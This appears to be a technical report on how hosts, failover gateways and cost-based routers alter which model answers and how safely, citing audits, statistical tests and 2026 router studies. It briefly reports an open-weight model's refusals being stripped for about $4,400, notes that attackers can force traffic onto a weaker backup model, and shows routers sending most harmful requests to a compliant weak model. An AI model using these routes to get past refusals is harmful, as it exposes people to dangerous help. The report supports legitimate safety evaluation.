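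Moonshot set its pass marks, 73 per cent for K2 Thinking and 80 per cent for K2-0905, by testing its own API repeatedly. Because the models choose words partly at random, two runs of K2 Thinking on Moonshot's own service agreed only 76 per cent of the time. If both runs made about 1,958 calls, they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the requests. With that much random variation allowed, a host could pass while consistently getting one kind of request wrong, such as those involving payments.

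Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced the new results and promoted the company's own API as better at tool calls, citing a test by the evaluation company Andon Labs. Moonshot has published half of the test requests, so hosts and customers can at least run part of the comparison themselves.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot expanded the verifier to six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the required decoding settings, and a host must pass it before taking the others. The other five cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. The mathematics test requires long answers because some memory and precision faults don't appear in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of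 the six checks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### When the template is wrong

vLLM is open-source software that many hosts use to run models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the author, an engineer, tried to reproduce Moonshot's results with the published K2-0905 files. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls on the test, and the engineer's copy produced 218.

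The engineer then built the input by hand with the template and sent it to the model directly, bypassing vLLM's usual formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were not to blame. There were three faults:

- The template needed an instruction to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's files accepted this instruction but did not declare it by name, and vLLM discards undeclared instructions for security reasons. Without the marker, the model simply continued the conversation as plain text.
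- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template expected text, so it pasted the computer code for the list into the conversation.
- The parser expected every tool call to have an identifier in Moonshot's format. If an earlier message contained a different format, the model sometimes copied it, and the parser threw the whole call away.

Moonshot corrected the first two faults in its published files without changing the weights. On a new run, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Its agreement with Moonshot's service rose to 83.57 per cent, about as high as that service's agreement with itself.

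The 318 remaining errors matter more for safety. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool that wasn't included in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's tool calls to the tools included in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

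Suppose a company withdraws a payment tool halfway through a conversation. Tests on Moonshot's service would suggest that Kimi stops calling the tool once it is withdrawn. At a host without the Enforcer, Kimi might still call it, and only a check in the company's own software would stop the payment. A safety case based on Moonshot's tests would have wrongly attributed the Enforcer's effect to the model.

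### The hosts' side

A host could have had the template faults just by running the original K2-0905 files exactly as Moonshot published them. Moonshot's test was also flawed, because some of its sample conversations contained tool-call identifiers that Moonshot's own API had generated in the wrong format. That API silently corrects such identifiers before they reach the model, so the flaw didn't affect Moonshot's service but could cause the model to make errors elsewhere. Moonshot later repaired the samples and advised hosts to correct identifiers as its API does.

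Hosts also face the most demand for a model at launch, when they know least about it. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* reports that differences between hosts peak at that time. Moonshot had code ready for vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, on the day it released Kimi K2, but getting everything right still took weeks.

Moonshot has since begun giving hosts early access to new models and working with the developers of the software they use. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, it replaced the usual text template with a program that encodes each message with exact control markers, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). This may have helped, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 11 hosts scores between 95 and 101 per cent of a reference copy's. Databricks scored lowest and offered a context window of 205,000 tokens, while the others offered a million.

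### The same differences in gpt-oss

When gpt-oss launched, OpenAI's Romain Huet warned developers that "performance and correctness can vary a bit" between hosts (quoted by ndurner in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*). *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports Artificial Analysis's scores for gpt-oss-120b, which took a mathematics competition 32 times at each host. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 per cent, while Amazon had 83.3, Microsoft's Azure 80.0 and CompactifAI 36.7. CompactifAI sells compressed models and had promised in a press release that they "retain original accuracy".

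Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 per cent. Until then, any safety case that specified high reasoning effort would have been wrong about Azure, even though the customer's settings would have looked correct.

Artificial Analysis now compares hosts regularly. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it runs the official weights on its own machines at the highest recommended precision as a reference. It then gives each host the same tests of tool calls, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, and averages the results as percentages of the reference. In late 2026 the scores for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 78 per cent at Google Vertex to 104 per cent at Amazon Bedrock. In August 2025 Amazon had been near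 the bottom, and Together, which now scored 81 per cent, had been among the leaders. The tests differed between the two dates, so some of this movement may not reflect changes at the hosts.

An average can also hide a serious fault. In August 2026 some gpt-oss-120b hosts answered 22 per cent of the tool-call tasks correctly, against 37 per cent for the reference. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, it would still average 86.5 per cent of the reference's score across the three.

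Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks hosts' bugs and instability as the biggest source of evaluation errors. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives Epoch AI's example of GLM-4.6, which scored about 80 per cent on graduate-level science questions at two hosts and below 40 per cent at two others. The causes included empty responses and length limits lower than the hosts had advertised.

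### A statistical test for two endpoints

Benchmarks can miss a change that doesn't affect the score. A more direct approach is to test whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the text of the answers.

The null hypothesis is that for every prompt *x* in a chosen set, the host gives each possible answer *y* with the same probability as a trusted copy of the model. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* the host, then

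$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x).$$

In the basic version, the tester uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects ten answers to each from both endpoints. That makes 250 answers per side, each up to 50 tokens long. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If $S_{PP}$ is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, $S_{QQ}$ for two from the host, and $S_{PQ}$ for one from each, the test statistic is

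$$D = S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}.$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, two answers from the host match in 14, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the host in 10. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the endpoints behaved identically, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be near zero.

To find out whether 6 is too large to be chance, the tester draws both sets of answers from the trusted copy and calculates *D*, then repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of these values are at least as large as the host's, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

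Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). Its median power was 77.4 per cent, meaning it caught a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. A harder version that compares characters instead of tokens always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but caught a switch between close relatives in the Llama family only about 75 per cent of the time.

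They then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit precision as faithful, and 11 endpoints still failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together passed every test even though it openly quantized its models. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and that the team shared no results with any host before publication.

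A failure shows that the answers differ, but they may not be worse or more dangerous. A pass is also limited evidence, since the test misses a typical change about one time in four. However, the test can detect changes well outside the subject of its prompts. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text.

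### When a host replaces only some answers

A host that wants to save money can send a cheaper model's answers to a fraction of requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for the number of test requests needed to catch this:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}.$$

Here *ε* is the share of requests for which the host substitutes the answer, *q* is the chance that a substituted answer reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution in the whole test. If the host substitutes 10 per cent of answers, one in five of those reveals the substitution, and the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing it, about 150 requests are enough. If the host substitutes only 1 per cent, the tester needs about 1,500. When the host lowers the model's precision, *q* depends on both the model and the prompts.

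Honest hosts also differ from one another, which makes a substitute model harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests against a collection of legitimate configurations. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift shared by all the answers, which an unusual decoding setting might cause, and counts the answers that are still extreme outliers. A substitute model tends to produce a few of these.

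They compared it with adapted versions of two earlier methods, Gao and colleagues' test and the one in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The latter checks how each answer ranks among 100 answers from a trusted copy. When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, neither earlier method ever detected it on short answers. The new method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent at all 26 ordinary hosts. But it almost never detected one older version of the same model in long answers, even when that version wrote a quarter of them.

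A safety case can't simply adopt this definition of an honest host. Mei and colleagues treat 4-bit weights and a default system prompt as legitimate, which makes sense for an auditor looking for fraud, but either could change how a model responds to a dangerous request. The developer's own service isn't a neutral standard either. One developer's endpoint discouraged repetition so strongly that the method wrongly flagged it as dishonest in 27 per cent of audits of short answers, until the researchers added such settings to their collection.

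If the host cooperates, a tester can go beyond testing the overall range of answers and check a particular answer against the claimed model. This check uses a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two methods.

### Few measurements of refusals

Published comparisons of hosts rarely cover safety. The ones described above measure tool calls, mathematics, science, recall or general similarity of text. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a blog post by ndurner, reports that security evaluation results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more depending on where the model ran. Although this result comes from one blogger and covers one model, the difference is large enough to justify checking other models.

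*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested how often five open-weight models helped with harmful requests, and found rates from 14.7 per cent for human trafficking to 85.7 per cent for surveillance. The researchers ran every model on their own machines, so the results don't cover commercial hosts. Because the rates varied so much by subject, a comparison of hosts would need to cover many subjects. A host could match the reference on one subject and differ on another.

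Equal tool-call accuracy doesn't show that hosts are equally safe. Moonshot's verifier would count a valid call to a payment tool as a success whether the account's owner or a thief requested it. Faults that lower accuracy could also increase or decrease refusals. A model that stops reasoning early might miss the harm in a disguised request, or might fail to work out a dangerous answer.

Measuring this directly takes a lot of prompts. If the reference copy answers 2 per cent of harmful requests and a host answers 4 per cent, a standard test with 1,000 prompts at each would detect the doubling about three times in four. Covering all 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b would take 15,000 prompts, and the operator would have to repeat the test whenever a host changed its software. For most products it would be less work to allow only two or three hosts and test those properly.

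## Gateways that choose a model or switch company during an outage

An operator that allows several hosts or models needs software to decide which one gets each request. A *gateway*, which sits between the application and the model suppliers, picks an endpoint, retries failed calls, and switches to another endpoint if retrying doesn't help. The application's code may contain only one name for all the endpoints, in which case a reviewer who reads it can't tell which companies' models might answer. For example, in November 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began letting customers call a pool of models through a single alias, according to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*.

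### Retry, fallback and return

The simplest gateways work down an ordered list of models. In an example from DataRobot's *Configure LLM provider fallback*, a guide for developers of AI agents, the gateway first tries GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on Microsoft's Azure, then a model that the customer runs on DataRobot, and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If an endpoint is unavailable or returns an error, the gateway retries it a set number of times before moving to the next. DataRobot recommends a low number, such as one, because the user waits through every attempt.

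The blog youngju.dev (2026) points out that in Cloudflare's gateway, a retry repeats the request on the same path, while a fallback can take a different one. Cloudflare allows up to five retries, with at most five seconds between them. Retrying the same endpoint doesn't expand the reachable set, but each new entry in the fallback list does. In DataRobot's example, the last entry is also far more capable than the first, so a safety case which argued that GPT-4o mini is too weak to do serious harm would stop applying during an outage.

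The operator also has to decide which errors count as failures. OpenAI's API can return an error when OpenAI suspects a cyberattack, and DataRobot's guide doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A gateway that treated every error alike would send a request that OpenAI had just blocked to another company's model. It would not reroute Anthropic's refusals, because they arrive as successful responses. The safety case therefore needs a list of the error codes that may trigger a fallback.

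Cloudflare lets customers switch to a fallback during an outage, when requests exceed a quota, or when spending exceeds a budget. Gateways can also switch when a request times out, so an operator who cuts the time limit from 30 seconds to 10 will send more requests to the backup without changing the list of models.

Many gateways temporarily stop using a failing endpoint. For example, a gateway might exclude an endpoint for 60 seconds after five failures in a row, then send it one trial request. If the trial succeeds, traffic returns to the first-choice endpoint. Otherwise the exclusion continues for another minute. This keeps users from waiting for a service that is down, but it also diverts requests that might have succeeded. If the first provider keeps recovering briefly and failing again, a long conversation can switch back and forth between two companies' models unless sticky routing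 keeps it on one.

### GitLab's manual switch

Engineers at GitLab, a platform for software developers, can switch models by hand. Each AI feature has default models built into the software GitLab deploys, and changing them normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. The method in GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook, a set of instructions for outages, takes two to five minutes. An engineer enters replacement models in a protected settings store and reruns the latest deployment, without changing the code.

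In the runbook's example, an engineer moves chat and code generation from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's Vertex AI to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. If a feature already lists several hosts, the engineer can leave out the one that is failing.

GitLab warns engineers to rerun only the latest deployment, because an older one could undo security fixes. An engineer in a hurry could therefore restore the service but reopen an old vulnerability, even with the right model in place. Switching back also takes longer than the original switch. Engineers remove the override after the outage but usually wait for the next routine deployment to apply the change, so the substitute model keeps answering until then.

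A reviewer who looked only at the code would miss the override. GitLab asks engineers to file a change request to create a record, and a safety case could require someone to check that record against a list of approved models. Similarly, Cloudflare built an automated code reviewer that fetches model overrides when it starts.

### What changes with the company

As with a move to another host, the first company's filters no longer apply when the backup comes from another company. The second company has its own filters and its own standards for refusal. It may answer something the first would have blocked, or refuse a question the product exists to answer, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

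The new model receives the operator's system prompt with the request but may follow it differently. Operators usually adjust a prompt's wording until one model behaves as they want. Suppose an operator tells a banking assistant not to give investment advice, and the first model applies this to comparisons between funds. A backup that applies the instruction more narrowly might make those comparisons. This is an inference from how people build products, not a measured result, but an operator can easily test it by running the same conversations on both models.

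Technical differences have caused failures. In August 2026 Faros, which sells software for managing engineering teams, described a five-day trial in which it redirected Claude Code requests from Claude Opus 4.8 to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The cost per request fell from 14.6 cents to 3.2 cents, but the company held off on a wider rollout because of an incompatibility with images.

A fault in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, was harder to see. Before a 2026 update, its automatic router silently dropped settings that operators had attached to a model's alias, as LiteLLM acknowledges in its release notes. If an operator had used those settings to limit the length of answers, the router would have ignored the limit while the configuration file still showed it, much as Azure ignored the reasoning effort that gpt-oss customers requested. Neither Faros nor LiteLLM reports a dangerous answer as a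 result.

Data terms can change as well. A hospital may have an agreement that forbids its main provider to store conversations, but no such agreement with the backup. For models that its *AI Gateway* reaches through OpenRouter, the web-hosting company Netlify allows only providers that promise not to store prompts or answers or train on them. If no such provider is available when a request arrives, the customer can't use that model. An operator could apply the same rule to safety testing by excluding any endpoint that hasn't passed.

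### Where the model came from

Switching companies may also mean switching to a model trained in another country. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026).

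Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An operator who put "Composer 2, by Anysphere" on a list of approved models would have named the product correctly but omitted the model it was built on.

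IANS also reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb's assistant and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, according to IANS, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could stop using most of the others almost at once. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would be little help in finding out which models they use.

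These cases show that a model's origin can be hard to trace and that a well-known American product may depend on a foreign model. They don't show that any of the three products gave worse or more dangerous answers as a result. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry focused on where the models and their training data came from and how companies acquire them. The inquiry didn't concern failover; all three companies deliberately chose these models for ordinary use.

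The committees claim that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises supporting evidence from independent researchers, who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A test with neutral prompts would miss such an effect, so the finding is a good reason to vary the prompts, but it is weaker evidence about any particular model. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China cited an earlier report on DeepSeek to support a claim about censorship and manipulation, although the letter concerned Airbnb's use of Qwen.

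Bot Mutiny also describes how somebody cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, for an estimated $4,400. The risk of such tampering comes from publishing the weights, so it also applies to American open-weight models.

Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically motivated in August and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. One of the chairmen's recommendations, an "AI bill of materials", would still help anyone who writes a safety case. IANS describes it as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

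Such a record needs separate entries for the country where a model was trained and the location of the server. The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but the model's training is the same wherever it runs. A gateway can change either the model or the server's location. Cloudflare offers models from Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance, MiniMax, Google and OpenAI, and customers can switch between them by changing one line of code. An operator that excludes every Chinese model could still have an untested American model as its backup.

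### Forty-four hours a year

Operators can easily neglect a backup because it rarely answers. If the first provider is available 99.5 per cent of the time, the backup answers every request for about 44 hours a year (0.005 × 8,760). The total grows if the backup stays in place after the provider recovers, as it can at GitLab. Ten outages a year, with six extra hours after each, would bring it to about 104 hours.

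Suppose the operator divides 10,000 test prompts according to traffic, so that the first model gets 9,950 and the backup gets 50. If neither model fails on any prompt, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts it received. This limit is 0.03 per cent for the first model and 6 per cent for the backup. The backup's limit applies to everyone who uses the product during an outage.

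The operator can also combine the two limits, weighting each by its share of the year's traffic:

$$0.995 \times \frac{3}{n_1} + 0.005 \times \frac{3}{n_2}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of prompts for the first model and $n_2$ the number for the backup. The table compares three ways to divide the 10,000 prompts, assuming again that neither model fails.

| First model / backup | Limit for the first model | Limit for the backup | Combined limit |
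|---|---|---|---|
| 9,950 / 50 (by traffic) | 0.030% | 6% | 0.060% |
| 9,340 / 660 | 0.032% | 0.45% | 0.034% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.060% | 0.060% |

The middle row, which divides the prompts in proportion to the square roots of the traffic shares, gives the lowest combined limit. Moving about 600 prompts to the backup makes its limit about 13 times tighter and barely changes the limit for the first model. An equal split gives the same combined limit as a split by traffic, but its limit for outages is 100 times as strict. So dividing the prompts by traffic is a poor choice even for an operator who cares only about the yearly total.

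Even if the backup makes few mistakes over a year, an outage concentrates them into a few days, when the staff who handle complaints are probably already busy. Attackers may also be able to reach the backup whenever they like. If the gateway gives each user a separate quota and switches models when a user exceeds it, anyone can reach the backup by sending enough requests. The backup could then answer nearly all of an attacker's requests, even if it serves only 0.5 per cent of all traffic.

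The third model on a fallback list needs testing too, because it could be in use for most of an outage. When a large provider fails, many of its customers' gateways may switch to the same alternative at once, and that provider may start to reject requests because of the surge. If the first two providers each failed 0.5 per cent of the time, independently, both would be down for only about 13 minutes a year, but such surges could make the total longer.

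An operator can find many of these problems by cutting off the first provider on purpose. The test should include conversations that the first model began and should run until traffic returns to normal. GitLab keeps separate settings for its test environment, so its engineers could rehearse the whole procedure there.

### When no answer is also dangerous

Failing closed avoids the untested backup, but it leaves the user without an answer. Cloudflare argues for automatic failover partly because agents make many calls in a row, and one failed call can break the chain. An agent that has taken a database offline to repair it may do more damage by stopping halfway than by finishing with a slightly worse model.

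People can also depend on getting an answer. Imagine a health service that receives 10,000 questions during an outage. Its usual model would have given seriously harmful advice to one caller, and the backup would give it to five. If the service gave no answers, 20 callers would come to serious harm because they delayed going to hospital. With the backup, 15 fewer callers would be seriously harmed than with no answers. The safety case should make this comparison because the usual model isn't available during an outage.

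These numbers are invented, and the argument is weak in practice if the operator has to guess them too. An operator who has never tested the backup has no grounds for assuming five harmful answers rather than 50, so the argument for failover depends on testing the backup before anyone needs it.

Operators have options besides a full replacement or an error message. The health service could show an emergency number and a few fixed instructions. A coding agent could finish its current step, then stop. GitLab's override applies to each feature separately, so engineers could move chat to another company's model while leaving a riskier feature switched off. When the same model is available at another host, switching to that host first would usually preserve more of the evidence.

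### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Many companies also use gateways to choose a model when nothing has failed, mainly to save money. A top model can cost 10 to 20 times as much as an average one, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. On 30 September 2026 Cloudflare introduced a router that weighs an answer's expected quality against its cost (*Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, 2026).

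Cloudflare's Auto Router, which is in public beta, uses a classifier to score each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes, and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

Suppose Opus 5.5 completes 80 of 100 tasks for $100. The router would then complete 70 for about $33, which reduces the cost per completed task from $1.25 to 48 cents but raises the number of failures from 20 to 30. If the classifier rates the stakes of tasks accurately, the ten extra failures will mostly be minor, such as clumsy summaries. Otherwise, some could be deleted files or wrong payments. The success rate would be 70 per cent either way, so a safety case needs to break down the failures by how much harm they could do.

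Complexity can be hard to judge too. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* used three of Google's Gemini models to compare a router that scored complexity by fixed rules with one that worked from the meaning of the request. With savings of about 58 per cent, the rule-based router got 71 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the other got 82. The rule-based router did not perform significantly better than a control that shuffled the choice of model at the same cost. Cloudflare uses a classifier rather than fixed rules, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it shows why a router needs to be compared with random choice.

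According to InfoQ, practitioners have questioned how well Cloudflare's router keeps track of the stakes over a long agent session, though they have not documented a failure. For example, a user might tell an agent at the start that a database contains live patient records, then write "now delete the old copies" fifty messages later. That last message is short and looks simple. Zuplo's *Smart Router Policy*, for another company's gateway, classifies only the last user prompt, so its classifier could not take the patient records into account. Cloudflare's score for context dependence might flag that the message relies on earlier ones, but the router would still need to process those messages to assess the stakes.

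LiteLLM tested a router with a small classifier on 21 command-line tasks. The router succeeded on 14 when the classifier read one message and on 16 when it read the last three user messages, but the cost rose by 44 per cent. With a better classifier that read only one message, the router also succeeded on 16 and cost less, so LiteLLM recommends improving the classifier instead. A difference of two tasks is too small to be conclusive, and even a very good classifier will miss a warning that appears only in a message it doesn't receive.

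With sticky routing, LiteLLM can keep a session on the model it chose for the first message, but a user who begins with "hello" may then get the cheapest model for the patient records as well. *Introducing Auto Routing on the TrueFoundry AI Gateway* (Jain, 2026) describes a rule that avoids this by letting a conversation move up to a stronger model but not back down. However, TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing* documentation says that the gateway classifies and routes each request separately, so operators should check which behaviour their version has.

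Staying with one model can also save money, because a new model has to process the full history again without the discount for stored text. Cursor therefore evaluates its own router on live conversations, where such costs appear, and judges it by user satisfaction and price. Neither measure would reliably detect a dangerous answer, since a user who asked for help with an attack may be satisfied with it.

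## Three studies of how routers handle risk

Three studies published in 2026 examine risk more directly than measures of cost and user satisfaction, which reveal little about where a router sends dangerous requests. In one, researchers counted how often harmful requests reached the weaker of two models. Another studied a router meant to pick the safest model for each request. The third set a statistical limit on how often a router's choice of the cheaper model makes an answer worse.

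### Harmful requests and the weaker model

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) introduced a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized"). Its 3,087 requests cover coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions such as writing and summarising, privacy, and safety. Many are deliberately easy enough for a weak model to answer as well as a strong one. A router that judged difficulty well would send these to the weak model and save money.

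Kassem and colleagues tested five routers that each choose between a strong and a weak model. Three are open-source and were trained on about 80,000 comparisons in which people picked the better of two chatbot answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. The other two are commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, one for Meta's Llama models and one for Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows the percentage of requests each router sent to the strong model, with a random choice for comparison.

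| Router | Simple coding | Simple arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (open-source) | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| BERT classifier (open-source) | 100 | 98 | 8 |
| Llama classifier (open-source) | 92 | 100 | 48 |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32 | 70 | 69.3 |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30 | 64 | 10 |
| Random choice | 57 | 50 | 50 |

The open-source routers sent nearly all the simple coding and arithmetic requests to the strong model, although those requests didn't need it, and sent at least half of the harmful requests to the weak one. Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers respond mainly to a request's subject rather than its difficulty. They also found that a request's wording can affect which model receives it.

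The safety test used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, as the weak one. GPT-4o refused every plainly worded harmful request, and Mistral complied with all of them. The harm rate of the routed system therefore equals the share of requests sent to Mistral, which was 96 per cent with the matrix factorization router. Random routing would have given about 50 per cent. A safety case based only on GPT-4o's perfect score would have left out almost all of the risk.

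The router's training data may explain the pattern. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to Mistral, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. People who compare chatbot answers vote for the one they prefer, and a refusal may often lose to an answer. A router trained on those votes could learn to count the strong model's refusals against it. Kassem and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a developer could check it by looking at how voters treated refusals.

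An operator can also change the route without retraining anything, by moving the threshold that sets how readily these routers use the strong model. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the strong model's share of one set of mathematics questions from 100 per cent to zero, and changed the routing of other categories too. Someone who adjusts the threshold to save money on mathematics may therefore also change which model answers harmful requests.

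The safety test used only 50 harmful requests, and the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral was as wide as it could be. If both models had refused everything, the same routing would have caused no harm. The figures for Amazon's routers show only where requests went, since Kassem and colleagues didn't report how often the models behind them complied. The 69.3 per cent figure is also odd, because no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage.

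### Which single model should a router beat?

A developer could directly train a router to avoid harm. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tests this idea on published results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. It uses 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, such as copyright. Two AI judges had already scored every answer, and the paper counts an answer as harmful if either judge did.

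The router in this study has a separate predictor for each model, which estimates from the words of a request how likely that model is to answer harmfully. The router then picks the model with the lowest estimate. To be worth using, it should do better than the simplest alternative, sending every request to the safest model.

The safest model on past requests may not be the safest on new ones. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of the training requests and model B to 12 per cent, but on the test requests A's rate is 15 per cent and B's is 9 per cent. A developer who has to choose before the test would pick A, while a researcher who looks at the test labels first can pick B and report 9 per cent. A router that gives harmful answers to 12 per cent of the test requests is therefore safer than the model the developer would have chosen, but less safe than the one chosen with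 hindsight.

The six-point difference in this example comes from having to choose without the test labels. The router must also choose without them, so comparing it with B is unfair. Yet LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, selects its best single model in hindsight. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) had already shown for accuracy that this practice makes routing look less useful than it is. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much the practice matters for harm.

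They split the requests in two ways. With a random split, where the training and test requests come from the same categories, the gap in harmful answers was only 0.3 to 3 per 100 requests. When they held back whole categories for the test, the gap rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 per 100. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers on unseen categories. Its figures for small pools are averages over many random selections from the 44 models and come from a separate run, so the gap for two models is 4.3 percentage points instead of 4.5.

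| Models available | Best single model, chosen with test labels | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

In every row, the router does worse than the hindsight choice and better than the realistic choice. With all 44 models, the hindsight choice scores zero because, for each group of test requests, at least one model gave no harmful answers, so even a perfect router could only have tied it.

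The loss can't be negative, because nobody can do worse by choosing with the answers in view, so only its size is informative. With all 44 models, it falls from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only the GPT-based judge counts. Removing the copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 393, shrinks the difference between unseen categories and a random split from 4.1 points to 1.1 for two models. On AIR-Bench, another set of tests with 87 models and 5,694 requests, the loss for two models was about 0.5 points on unseen categories and 0.02 on a random split. LLMRouterBench's own practice caused no loss with its full set of 20 models. Because the loss varies so much, a developer should measure it on the requests that matter to the product instead of borrowing a figure from HELM.

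### A router that mostly served one model

Bhatti and Vaddina also split the router's excess harm into two parts. Let *D* be the router's harm rate minus that of the fixed model. Let *ρ* be the share of requests that the router sends to some other model, and *L* the average increase in harm on those requests. Then

$$D = \rho \times L.$$

Requests that stay with the fixed model get the same answers either way, so they add nothing to *D*. If a router reroutes 10 per cent of requests and the harm rate on those requests rises from 3 to 8 per cent, *D* = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. When the router does better than the fixed model, *L* is negative.

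With all 44 models, the router gained its advantage by picking a better single model for two of the five test groups into which Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests. In each of those two groups, it sent every request to a model other than the developer's fixed choice, and the harm rate was 7.7 points lower on average. In the other three groups, it used the developer's choice for every request. In the formula, *ρ* is therefore 0.4 and *D* = 0.4 × (−7.7) ≈ −3.1 points, which matches the table.

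With a small pool, the router usually served the developer's fixed choice for every test request, doing so in 82 to 91 per cent of cases. It used more than one model within a test group in only 0.5 per cent of draws with two models, and in no draws with more than two.

The reason is in how the researchers tuned it. Let $p_i(x)$ be the predicted chance that model *i* answers request *x* harmfully, and $\bar p_i$ the average of that prediction over all requests. The router gives each model the score

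$$s_i(x) = \lambda\, p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\, \bar p_i$$

and picks the lowest. If *λ* is 1, the router relies fully on the individual request. If *λ* is 0, it ignores the request and always picks the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data decide, and the best value was almost always zero.

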